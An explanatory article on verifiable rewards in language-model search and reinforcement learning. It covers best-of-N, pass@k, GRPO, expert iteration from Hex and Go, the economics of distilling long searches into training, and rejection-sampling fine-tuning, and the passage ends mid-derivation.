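# Verifiable rewards in search and in training: reusing checked answers found by long search

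## What is a verifiable reward, and how do search and training each use it?

A verifiable reward is a score that a program gives to an answer after checking it. Some answers can be checked this way. For example, a program can check whether a formal proof follows the rules of its logic, run tests on a piece of code, or quickly calculate how good a proposed mathematical construction is. Developers of language models use these scores in both search and training. In search, the model makes many attempts at a hard problem, and the score is used to select the best one. In training, the score determines which attempts the model becomes more likely to produce. Developers combine the two uses when a model finds an answer that passes the check after a great deal of computation on one problem, and they want later versions of the model to reach such answers with less computation.

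A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine that distribution. An *attempt* is one complete answer sampled from the model, including its reasoning. The probability of an attempt is the product of its token probabilities. The model is therefore a *policy*, meaning a distribution over the attempts it may produce for a given problem. Trying again can help because two attempts at the same problem usually differ.

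A *verifier* is a procedure that scores an answer regardless of how the model found it. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) pairs every training question with its own verifier, a function that maps a response to 0 or 1, whereas most datasets pair each question with a reference answer. The paper mentions Sudoku, where filling in the grid can be hard but checking a full grid is easy. Search and training both rely on checking being easier than solving, since both need to run the check thousands of times.

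### Three verifiers

Lean is a proof assistant, software in which mathematicians write proofs in a formal language. A user builds a proof by applying *tactics*, small programs that each advance the argument by a logical step, and Lean's kernel then checks the finished proof. The kernel only accepts or rejects, so it rejects a proof with one bad step just as it rejects gibberish. Designers can still build a richer reward on top of this yes-or-no result. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind prover that receives a reward of −1 for each tactic it applies, so a short proof gets a higher reward than a long one.

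For code, the usual verifier is a set of unit tests, each of which runs the program on a fixed input and checks the output. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 small Python problems they wrote, with an average of 7.7 tests each. They ran the programs instead of comparing their text with a reference solution because wrong programs often scored higher on textual similarity than correct ones. Passing the tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, though, because it may still fail on untested inputs.

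In the third example, the checker returns a number. The task is to place 26 circles inside a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. An evaluation program rejects any layout in which circles overlap or extend outside the square, and otherwise returns the sum, which is a lower bound on the optimum. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) lists 2.634 as the best human result and 2.63586 as the result of AlphaEvolve, a search system from Google DeepMind. A continuous score ranks a layout worth 2.62 above one worth 2.50 even though neither is a record, whereas Lean's kernel only accepts or rejects a proof.

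A simpler check is often enough for school and competition mathematics. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes telling the model to put its final answer in a set format, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known answer. This works only for problems that somebody has already solved. The Lean kernel and the circle-packing program need no stored solution, so they can be used on open problems.

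### Searching with a verifier

One HumanEval problem can illustrate both uses of the reward. The task is to write a function that takes a list of whole numbers and returns the sum of the odd ones in even positions. Codex, the 12-billion-parameter OpenAI model that Chen and colleagues tested, passed with probability 0.17 on a single attempt. Such exercises are trivial for current models, but the published success rate makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

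*Search* means spending computation at inference time, on many attempts or on linked ones, while the weights stay fixed. Its simplest form is *best-of-N*: sample $N$ independent attempts $y_1, \dots, y_N$ at problem $x$, run the verifier $V$ on each, and keep the one with the highest score. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes it as

$$y^* = \arg\max_{y_i} V(x, y_i).$$

In eight attempts at the list problem, Codex will typically produce one or two programs that pass. The tests identify them, and the user receives one. If the user asks the same question tomorrow, the model's weights will be the same, so each attempt will still have a 0.17 chance of passing and eight attempts will take as much compute as they did today. Niu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence*, distinguish scaling from learning on this basis, since extra computation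 during inference typically leaves no lasting change in the model.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gain from repeated attempts comes from the verifier, using a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct standalone functions. With one attempt per problem, the model solved 37.7% of HumanEval. With 100 attempts per problem, it solved 77.5% when the unit tests were used to choose among them, but only 44.5% when the choice was the attempt to which the model gave the highest average log-probability per token. For about a third of the problems, then, the 100 attempts included a correct program, but the one with the highest average log-probability was wrong.

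Tree search keeps the partial progress that best-of-N discards by starting every attempt from scratch. In AlphaProof, a neural network takes the current state of a Lean proof and outputs promising tactics and an estimate of how hard the rest of the proof will be. Lean runs the tactics, and each one that works leads to a new state, which becomes a branch of the tree. The search then mostly explores the branches with the best estimates. If a branch splits into several independent subgoals, the search must prove all of them. Tree search suits problems where a program can inspect the state of a partial answer. In ordinary written reasoning, no program like Lean checks the intermediate steps, so the search needs another way to judge which ones to continue from.

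Evolutionary search tries to improve complete answers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaEvolve does this with a population of programs. The system puts some of the better-scoring programs into a prompt, a language model writes modified versions, an evaluator runs and scores these, and the best become available for later prompts. For hard constructions, each program is itself a search routine with a fixed time budget, such as 100 seconds, and its score is that of the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can thus produce a program that tests millions of candidates with little compute. Late attempts are usually much better than early ones because they start from better programs, although the same model writes them. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026)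 points out that experience gathered this way can improve the next prompt but never the policy.

### Counting attempts with pass@k

The standard measure of what repeated attempts can achieve is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If a single attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, all $k$ fail with probability $(1-p)^k$, so

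$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

When the verifier is exact, this is also the success rate of best-of-N with $N = k$. Chen and colleagues give single-attempt success rates for three HumanEval problems, and the formula turns them into the following values:

| Problem | $k=1$ | $k=8$ | $k=100$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one to every number in a list | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Sum the odd numbers in even positions | 17% | 77% | over 99% |
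| Decode a string scrambled in groups of three letters | 0.5% | 4% | 39% |

Extra attempts barely help with the first problem, but they quickly make a large difference on the second. The third needs about a thousand attempts before success is nearly certain.

Two traps come with the measure. The formula holds for one problem, and it goes wrong if $p$ is an average over several. The three problems above have a mean success rate of 36%, and putting that into the formula with $k=8$ gives 97%. The true average of their pass@8 values is 60%, because the easy problem cannot lend its surplus successes to the hard one. The other trap is estimation. Nobody knows $p$ exactly, and since the formula is curved, inserting a noisy estimate of $p$ gives a result that is too low on average. Chen and colleagues therefore draw a larger number $n$ of attempts (200 in their case), count the $c$ correct ones,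 and compute

$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k},$$

which is the share of all possible groups of $k$ attempts, out of the $n$, that contain at least one success.

### Training with a verifier

In reinforcement learning, the model makes attempts, and the training procedure changes the weights so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. When the score comes from a verifier, the method is called *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models, introduced the name. Earlier practice relied on a reward model, a second neural network trained to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a function that checks each answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing otherwise.

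One step of RLVR begins the same way as best-of-N. The current policy generates a group of attempts at a problem, and the verifier scores each one. Best-of-N then returns the highest-scoring attempt and discards the rest, whereas RLVR uses the whole group, including the failures, to update the policy's weights. The next step starts from the updated policy.

The most common recipe for that change is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It has to settle what counts as a good score, since a reward of 1 means little on a problem that the model always solves. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict the expected reward. GRPO drops that network and uses the average of the group as the standard. If the rewards of the $G$ attempts in a group have mean $\bar{r}$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the *advantage*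 of attempt $i$, which earned reward $r_i$, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}.$$

All attempts in a group face the same problem, so the comparison cancels out its difficulty, as Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, explains. Leaving aside some safeguards, the weights $\theta$ then move in the direction

$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x).$$

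Here $\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$ is the probability that the policy gives to attempt $y_i$, and moving the weights along the gradient of its logarithm makes that attempt more likely. The advantage multiplies this gradient, so the update raises the attempt's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative. The larger the advantage's magnitude, the larger the update.

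Suppose that two of eight attempts at the list problem pass the tests, which happens in about a quarter of groups at a success rate of 0.17. The rewards are two ones and six zeros, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of $0.75 / 0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 \approx -0.58$. The eight advantages sum to zero. If six of the eight had passed, each success would have received +0.58 and each failure −1.73. GRPO therefore reinforces a rare success more strongly than a common one, but a group with no successes provides no training signal, which is the usual case on very hard problems.

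Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage because the tests check only the program as a whole. A pointless detour in a correct attempt therefore becomes more likely, along with the line that solved the problem. Training favors the useful parts over the useless ones only across many groups, because the useful parts appear more often in attempts that pass.

The safeguards limit how far one batch can move the policy. GRPO compares each token's new probability with its probability when it was sampled, and stops rewarding changes beyond a set limit, typically about 20% either way. Most versions also add a penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model.

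A single training step changes little. *DeepSeek-R1* describes training one of its two models, R1-Zero, for 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 attempts per question, for a total of more than five million attempts. During training, the model's average single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. That gain stays in the weights. Suppose training lifts the success rate on the list problem from 0.17 to 0.5. A single attempt then succeeds about as often as the best of four did before, and the user no longer needs the tests to pick out a correct answer from several attempts. Training needs a verifier only beforehand, whereas search needs one at the moment of answering. Part of what training teaches may also carry over to problems that have no verifier.

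Standard RLVR training also differs from search in that it raises the average reward over all attempts, while search keeps only the best one. Suppose one policy packs the 26 circles to a sum of 2.60 on every attempt, and another produces an invalid layout 99 times in 100 and a sum of 2.636 otherwise. The first has a far higher average reward, but with 300 attempts and a verifier, the second has a 95% chance of finding its near-record layout. Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that in discovery problems, a policy with a very low average reward is perfectly good if it reaches a new record once.

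GRPO as described here learns from small groups of attempts that the current policy has just produced. Verma warns that these attempts can be only slightly out of date. If they come from a much older version of the model, or from another model, the probability comparisons become meaningless, and the problem doesn't show up in the training loss. A long search usually produces a different kind of answer. It may be the single success in thousands of attempts, or the last in a long chain of programs, each written by a model that had the previous one in its prompt. The answer has passed the check, but a policy that sees only the problem statement would almost never write it. Developers can store the answer with its *trace*, the written reasoning and answer of the attempt, and use both in a later round of training. Niu and colleagues call this training-time amortization, because computation done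 once during search is meant to benefit every later use of the model. What can training do with a checked answer found by a long search?

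## Why might an answer found by long search be worth training on?

Once a search has solved a problem, anyone can look up the answer, so no later model needs to solve it again. Training on that answer is worthwhile only if the model then does better on other problems or reaches similar answers with less computation. Both effects appeared early in board games, where researchers trained neural networks on moves chosen by a slow search and then used the networks to guide the search.

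### Search as a teacher

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced *expert iteration* using the game of Hex. Two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, and the first to connect their two sides wins. The *expert* is Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates moves by playing simulated games to the end and runs more simulations for moves that have done well so far. The *apprentice* is a neural network that picks a move from the board position without simulating any games. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert searches from each position, and the apprentice is trained to predict the expert's choice of move. The improved apprentice then guides the expert's next searches toward promising moves.

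The training target keeps more of the search than its final choice. If the expert ran $n(s)$ simulations from position $s$, and $n(s,a)$ of them tried move $a$, training minimizes

$$-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)} \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the network gives to the move. When two moves are about equally strong, the search divides its simulations between them, and the network loses little by favoring either one. A network trained this way was about 50 Elo points stronger than one trained only on the chosen moves, although both predicted the expert's moves about equally well. Elo is a scale of playing strength on which a 200-point advantage means winning about three games in four.

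After training on 400,000 positions, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against the search it had copied, which ran 10,000 simulations for every move. This is distillation of search, in which a network learns to produce directly the moves that previously took thousands of simulated games to find.

Putting the network back into the search gave a much larger gain. With 10,000 simulations each, guided search beat plain search in 97% of games. Running the network halves the speed of the search, so plain search could run twice as many simulations in the same time. But plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against plain search with the original number. So in Hex, using the stored results of earlier searches improved play far more than spending the same time on further searching.

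A network that copies a fixed expert is unlikely to become much stronger than that expert. Anthony and colleagues describe the gap between apprentice and expert as the upper bound on what the apprentice can learn in one round. Expert iteration raises this bound every round because improving the apprentice also improves the expert. Late in training, the apprentice comfortably outplayed experts from earlier rounds, even though those experts used search and it did not. Old search results also remained somewhat useful. A version trained on every position collected so far seemed slightly stronger than one trained on only the latest 243,000, although weaker experts had chosen the older moves.

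DeepMind developed the same loop independently for Go. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play and used no human games. Its network takes a position and outputs move probabilities $p$ and a value $v$, an estimate of who will win. A search of 1,600 simulations, guided by the network, turns $p$ into better move probabilities $\pi$. When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, $z = \pm 1$. Apart from a term that keeps the weights small, training minimizes

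$$(z - v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p.$$

The first term moves the predicted value toward the actual result, and the second moves the network's move probabilities toward those of the search. Silver and colleagues call the search a "policy improvement operator" because it takes a policy and returns a stronger one. Training moves the network toward that stronger policy, and the next search uses the updated network.

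They published ratings for the final network both with and without search:

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan, which beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee, which beat Lee Sedol in 2016 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search, 5 seconds per move | 5,185 |

The network alone came within 90 Elo points of AlphaGo Fan, which searched on 176 graphics processors. Training had therefore stored a great deal of what search finds in the weights. Search still added 2,130 points, which by the Elo formula means the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. Both ratings come from the same point in training, so they can't show whether the gap was growing or shrinking.

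Go suits this loop unusually well. The rules determine the winner of every finished game, the program can play as many games as it likes, and search provides a training target for each move. All the positions belong to the same game, so what the program learns from one often applies to another. AlphaProof uses a similar loop for Lean proofs, but an open problem in mathematics may yield only one checked answer, and the next problem may look different.

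### How much search can training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured how much search compute more training can replace. Jones trained about 200 networks to play Hex with AlphaZero, a later version of the AlphaGo Zero method, and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. Every network trained with a search tree of 64 nodes, where each node is one position. For the final tests on a 9×9 board, Jones varied the tree from 1 to 512 nodes. At equal playing strength, each tenfold increase in training compute allowed about a fifteenfold cut in search compute, until the search was down to a single node.

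Since $\log_{10} 15 \approx 1.18$, the compute $S$ that each search needs to reach a given strength falls with training compute $T$ as

$$S \propto T^{-1.18}.$$

A network that needs 450 units of search to reach a certain rating could reach it with 30 units after ten times as much training, and with 2 units after a hundred times as much. At any fixed point in training, the network's strength follows an S-shaped curve as search increases. Once the curve levels off, only a better network helps.

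Jones had expected search to need much less compute than training and was surprised that one could so easily replace the other. Jones's explanation is that search has to find a good move for only one position, while training has to improve play over the whole distribution of positions. Training therefore takes more compute, but the improvement is available in every later game. Much of the training consists of search, since AlphaZero searches before each move of its practice games. The exchange rate between training and search compute thus partly compares search whose results go into the weights with search that starts again at every move.

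Another of Jones's findings makes training look like best-of-N done in advance. A Hex agent with twice the training compute of its opponent won about two-thirds of their games. The same win rate appears in a toy game where each player draws as many random numbers as it has compute, and the highest number wins. A player with $2n$ draws against an opponent's $n$ has a two-thirds chance of holding the highest of the $3n$ numbers. Jones suggests that each Hex agent may in effect have a pool of strategies that grows with its compute, but allows that the match may be a coincidence.

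All of this comes from small networks playing Hex, a game in which perfect play sets a known limit on performance. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that playing strength also grows predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago, but it cites only Jones for the trade between training and search. No one should expect the figure of 15 to hold for language models. People have applied only the broader finding to them, that more of one can make up for less of the other.

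### From board games to reasoning models

In January 2025, Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, applied this reasoning to OpenAI's o1, a language model that writes out long reasoning before it answers. Gwern argued in a comment, quoted by Willison (2025), that much of the point of a model like o1 is to produce training data for its successor, o3. When o1 reaches the right answer after several dead ends, a developer can cut the dead ends from the trace and train the next model on the direct route. Gwern also recommended Jones's paper to explain why developers can't simply keep searching with the same model. Search raises scores immediately, Gwern argued, but its gains soon flatten, and then only a smarter model can improve the search.

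A calculation shows why the gains from extra search might flatten. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, the model gets each step right half the time, and the verifier checks only the finished answer. On average, one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. A solution with twenty steps needs about a million attempts. If training raises the success rate of each step to 80%, the expected number of attempts falls to about 9 for ten steps and 87 for twenty. On long problems, a moderately better policy can therefore help more than any practical amount of extra search.

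The calculation depends on when the verifier checks the attempt, and the case for training is strongest where search gets the least guidance along the way. If a program could check after every step whether the attempt was still on course, the original model would need only about 20 tries for the ten steps, and training would reduce that to 12 or 13. Lean falls between this case and checking only at the end, because it checks whether each step is valid but not whether it leads toward a proof.

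In the same comment, Gwern also conjectured that the laboratories would keep their most expensive models private, use them mainly to generate data, and release smaller models trained on the output. The evidence was indirect, such as the optimism of OpenAI employees on social media and the price and speed of released models. Gwern noted that it was unclear whether OpenAI trained on its customers' sessions with o1-pro, the most expensive version of o1.

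Gwern had two doubts about how widely the method would work. First, a model that becomes very good at coding does not automatically become good at booking plane tickets, and o1 had done worse than its predecessor on some benchmarks. Second, most tasks have no ground truth comparable to the rules of Go, which AlphaZero cannot cheat. Even in mathematics, a proof checker can establish that a theorem is true but not that it is worth knowing. Gwern therefore expected progress to level off on tasks without a ground truth, but allowed that training on sufficiently varied tasks might produce a sudden jump in generality. Worthless theorems are less of a concern when people choose the problems, since a proof of a famous conjecture is valuable however it was found.

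Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) make a similar proposal in *AlphaEvolve*, the Google DeepMind paper that introduced the evolutionary search system. They write that "a natural next step will be to consider distilling" the system's performance into the next generation of base models. They expect this to be valuable in itself and likely to improve the next version of AlphaEvolve. The paper reports no experiment that tests the proposal.

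Their other experiments do support two of its premises. When they turned off evolution and gave the language model the same starting program every time, results on matrix multiplication and sphere packing got worse for the same compute. The search therefore reaches programs that repeated sampling from one starting point doesn't, so there is something to distill. Results on matrix multiplication also got worse when they used only a small language model, so a stronger base model should make the search stronger. The step between these premises, that training on the results of search makes the base model stronger, remains untested.

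A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reviewed the system's uses, from DNA sequencing to chip design, without mentioning distillation. The search has already helped later models in another way, by making training faster rather than by supplying answers to train on. Novikov and colleagues report that it found a way to speed up one of the operations used in training Gemini, Google's language model, by 23% on average, which shortened Gemini's overall training time by 1%.

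### What does a checked answer add to what the model already knows?

An obvious objection to all these plans is that a model's output can't contain anything the model lacks. Information theory has a formal version of this, the data processing inequality, under which processing data can't add information about its source. Gwern's *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* gives two replies that apply to checked answers.

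The first is that selection adds information. A random output may teach a later model nothing, but someone who picks the best of 1,024 outputs adds up to 10 bits. The same arithmetic works for a verifier. If a fraction $p$ of attempts pass, learning that a particular attempt has passed provides

$$-\log_2 p$$

bits. That is 1 bit when half of all attempts pass, 10 bits when one in 1,024 does, and about 20 when one in a million does. An answer from a long search therefore tells the model more than an answer it usually gets right. But the information grows only with the logarithm of the search. Going from 10 bits to 20 takes about a thousand times as many attempts, so a developer who wants training signal as cheaply as possible would do better with many problems of moderate difficulty than with one extremely hard one.

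Gwern's second reply is that outputs can store computation. The rules of chess fit on a page, and in principle a short program could work out perfect play from them, given an astronomical amount of computation. Games played by Stockfish, a strong chess program, therefore contain no information beyond the rules. Yet a language model trained on those games can learn to play fairly well without any search, because each move records the result of calculations too large for the model to repeat. In the same way, a model trained on the best of $n$ attempts learns to give, in a single attempt, answers closer to those it would get by making $n$ attempts and picking the best.

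Training can also make a verifier's information useful where the verifier can't be applied. In Go, for example, the rules score only finished games, but AlphaGo Zero's value output, trained on the results of millions of games, estimates the winner from an unfinished position.

Training a language model on checked answers most directly helps a user who wants a program but has no tests for it. Search helps this user much less than it helps one with tests, as Chen and colleagues found when they used Codex's own probabilities to choose among its attempts. But if the model's developer has tests for similar problems, training can make the model more likely to write a correct program on its first attempt.

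Experiments are needed to show how far the benefit of this training extends beyond similar problems. Moving from tested programs to untested programs of the same kind requires much less generalization than moving from proofs to legal advice, where no program checked the model's work. Gwern's essay explains why training on selected outputs can help in principle, but it reports no measurements for either case.

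### When does the training pay for itself?

Even if training on search results works, it may cost more than it saves. Suppose a model needs 1,000 attempts to solve a typical problem before training and 10 afterward, and that the training costs as much as 1,000,000 attempts. Without training, $N$ problems cost $1{,}000N$ attempts. With training, they cost $1{,}000{,}000 + 10N$. The two are equal when

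$$N = \frac{1{,}000{,}000}{1{,}000 - 10} \approx 1{,}010.$$

Beyond about 1,010 problems, training is the cheaper choice. The result depends on the number of attempts saved per problem, so a less impressive improvement can be nearly as good:

| Attempts per problem after training | Problems needed to break even |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 |
| 100 | 1,111 |
| 500 | 2,000 |
| 900 | 10,000 |

Whether training transfers to new problems matters much more than whether it cuts the attempts needed per problem to 10 or to 100. If training helps with only one new problem in ten and leaves the others at 1,000 attempts, the average saving falls from 990 attempts to 99, and the break-even point rises to about 10,100 problems. A model that improves only on the problems in its training set never breaks even, because those problems already have answers.

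Training is easier to justify when it reuses old searches, because producing the data usually takes most of the compute. Anthony and colleagues found that expert iteration spends most of its running time on search, which is orders of magnitude slower than the network evaluations made during training. Suppose that 900,000 of the million attempts above were searches that somebody had already run because they wanted the answers. Turning the results into training data then adds only the remaining 100,000 attempts, and the trained model saves that many after about 101 problems.

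With an exchange rate like Jones's, one can also ask how much training is best. The total cost of handling $N$ problems is $T + NS$, where $S$ falls as $T^{-1.18}$. Setting the derivative with respect to $T$ to zero gives

$$T = 1.18\,NS.$$

The plan that uses the least total compute puts about 54% of it into training and 46% into all later searches. A developer who expects more problems should increase both in the same proportion. Even a developer who only wants to minimize compute may therefore want a good deal of both. This result holds only over the range where the exchange rate between training and search compute holds, and for Hex that range ends when search is down to one node.

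Searches for major results now cost enough to make reusing their answers tempting. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved one of the Millennium Prize problems by proving that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that a group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. Another model took 17 more hours to translate the proof into Lean and check it. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports the company's estimate that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

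Willison (2026) arrives at the same sum by pricing 300 billion output tokens at the public rate for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's best released model at the time. Those tokens cover every problem the agents attempted. The 130 billion used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million at that rate. Nobody will pay for the same theorem again, so the return on training would have to come from other problems. If training on the record of the search made each of ten later searches of the same size 10% cheaper, it would save as much as the original search cost.

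During the search, agents received earlier results in their prompts. Nearly 100 agents took about 50 hours to show that the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, can also produce infinite speeds. OpenAI gave that solution to the agents working on Navier–Stokes, and later collected the most useful insights from separate groups and shared them. Partway through, it also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. Search and training therefore both improved during those 88 hours, and OpenAI does not report how much each contributed.

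OpenAI also does not mention training any model on the proof, or on the 2.7 million messages the agents exchanged while finding it. In the announcement, it mentions training data only when discussing a dispute over credit. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been working on the closely related Euler problem and had put their drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. According to Live Science, Buckmaster asked whether the model had trained on those sessions and got no answer. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before its release. It says de-identified data from their use of its products is unlikely to have helped improve its models, but that it cannot rule this out.

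Willison generalizes the dispute by asking how likely it is that training on one user's partial solution to a Millennium Prize problem, worked out with ChatGPT, would let a later model solve the problem for someone else first. To find out, a laboratory would have to train two copies of a model, one with the partial solution in its data and one without, and compare how much search each needed to solve the problem.

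## How is a search result turned into training data, and do repeated rounds keep paying?

The simplest way to train on the results of a search is *rejection-sampling fine-tuning*. A developer samples many attempts at each problem, runs the verifier on them, and throws out the ones that fail. The model then trains on the accepted attempts as it would on text that people had written. If $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the accepted attempts at problem $x$, training minimizes

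$$-\sum_{i=1}^{m} \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x),$$

added up over all problems. The developer can then search with the new model and repeat the process, which makes it a form of expert iteration.

The method is older than today's reasoning models. In 2022, Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, in which a language model writes out its reasoning for questions with known answers and trains on the reasoning that led to correct ones. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the answer and asked for reasoning that led to it. Singh and colleagues' ReST-EM (2023) omitted these hints and limited how many solutions each problem could contribute. In rStar-Math (2025), Guan and colleagues at Microsoft replaced independent attempts with tree search and ran four rounds of search and training on models with up to 7 billion parameters. However, they generated the first round's data with a 236-billion-parameter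 model, so some of the improvement came from copying a larger model.

### What each step leaves out

Chaudhry (2026, *Is it RL or Data?*) ran the basic pipeline on program-generated puzzles. A puzzle might start with all the whole numbers in a range, apply some filters and transformations, and ask for the sum or median of what is left. Each puzzle has one integer answer, so the check is exact. Chaudhry sampled eight attempts per puzzle from Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model, and called a puzzle easy if at least six were correct, medium if two to five were, and hard if at most one was. The main training set had 33 easy, 33 medium and 34 hard puzzles.

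Developers often drop problems at one or both ends of this scale before training. *SlimSearcher* (2026), which trains agents to research questions on the web, runs each question four times and keeps those with both successes and failures. *EmbodiedMind* (2026), on models for robots, describes keeping a limited share of the problems the model always solves and dropping all those it never solves. A question the model gets right half the time passes the four-run filter with probability $1 - 2 \times (1/2)^4 = 87.5\%$, while one it gets right once in a hundred runs passes with probability of about 4%. Filtering saves compute, but it removes most of the problems on which a long search would have found something new.

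Training only on problems with both successes and failures may not help. Before running the experiment, Chaudhry predicted a gain from restricting the training set to the 73 puzzles with at least one success and one failure in eight attempts. Test accuracy was 66.9%, compared with 69.6% for the full set. The 2.7-point drop may be noise, since evaluating the same model on a different machine could shift the score by as much as 2.3 points, but there is no sign of a benefit.

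The search itself tilts the data toward easy problems. The full set had 100 puzzles, 34 of them hard, and the search made 192 attempts at each. This produced 7,961 distinct correct attempts to train on, but only 595 of them (7.5%) were for hard puzzles. Five puzzles had no correct attempts and so added no training data. The base model solved 29.0% of the hard test puzzles, and models fine-tuned on different selections of puzzles solved between 23.3% and 29.7%.

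Capping the number of accepted attempts per problem, as in ReST-EM, reduces the imbalance. With a cap of ten, hard puzzles could have supplied up to about 30% of the data here. *SlimSearcher* uses a cap of one, keeping the correct trace for each question that uses the fewest tool calls and tokens.

Keeping only one trace per problem can make the trained model less useful for further search. Chew Chia, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, trained small networks on an artificial task in which every situation has four equally good kinds of action. When the 1,000 training examples came from 1,000 different situations, the network learned one kind of action for each and almost never tried the others. Drawing 100 samples instead of 10 barely helped. When the 1,000 examples covered 100 situations ten times each,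 the network found many more of the good actions. The difference disappeared with 100,000 examples, and the networks were of a type used to control robots, so the result may not carry over to language models. Still, it gives developers who plan to search again a reason to keep several different solutions to each problem.

Verification can also accept bad reasoning, since a wrong argument may end in the right number. Tencent's *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report on a vision-language model for robots, therefore adds two more filters. In the first, another language model rejects traces that repeat themselves, take shortcuts or depart from what the image shows. The second favors questions on which several attempts agree, because a single success may be a lucky guess. If a long search succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, there will usually be no second success to agree with it, so the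 second filter would disfavor the question even when an exact verifier such as Lean has already ruled out a lucky guess.

A developer must also decide whether to edit the trace. Gwern proposed cutting out the dead ends, and choosing the shortest trace has much the same effect. The model then learns a direct route, but its training data contains no examples of noticing a mistake and going back. It will still make mistakes, though. If it gets each of ten steps right 90% of the time, about 65% of its attempts will contain at least one error.

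For navigation, Tencent's developers trained a model to recover from mistakes without training it to make them. They let the learned policy steer for part of the route, including into wrong turns, and recorded what an ideal navigator would do from every position it reached. They then trained the model only on the ideal navigator's actions. Written mathematics has no equivalent expert that can supply the right next step after any arbitrary mistake, so the usual way to preserve a recovery is to leave the failed attempt in the trace.

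### What can failed attempts teach?

Chaudhry compared fine-tuning with GRPO, which also learns from failures, on the same 100 puzzles with 19,200 attempts each. On the test puzzles, the base model scored 67.3%, fine-tuning 69.6% and GRPO 78.8%. On the hard puzzles, GRPO raised the base model's accuracy from 29.0% to 58.0%. Poorly chosen settings are unlikely to explain fine-tuning's lower score, because Chaudhry tried nine settings for fine-tuning on each set of puzzles and only one for GRPO.

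Learning from failed attempts can't explain all of GRPO's advantage over fine-tuning. GRPO also sampled from the current model at each of its 300 steps, while all the attempts used for fine-tuning came from the base model. An experiment on saved attempts suggests that the model they come from matters a great deal. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) stored every attempt from a 1,000-step reinforcement learning run on mathematics problems, then tried to recover the gains by training a fresh copy of the original model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on those attempts.

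Repeating the original updates on the saved attempts failed badly. Accuracy rose at first and then fell almost to zero within 100 steps. The cause lies in the average reward that methods like GRPO subtract. Let $\pi$ be the policy that wrote the attempts at a problem, $p$ its success rate, and $\pi^+$ the distribution of its successful attempts alone. For the policy $q$ in training, the update follows the gradient of

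$$w\,p\,\Big[-\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+ \,\|\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, q)\Big],$$

where KL measures how far the second distribution is from the first, and $w$ is a weight that depends on the algorithm. The first term pulls $q$ toward the successes. The second comes from subtracting the average and pushes $q$ away from $\pi$. It has no effect while the two policies are identical, but once rounding errors or other small differences separate them, each update can drive them further apart.

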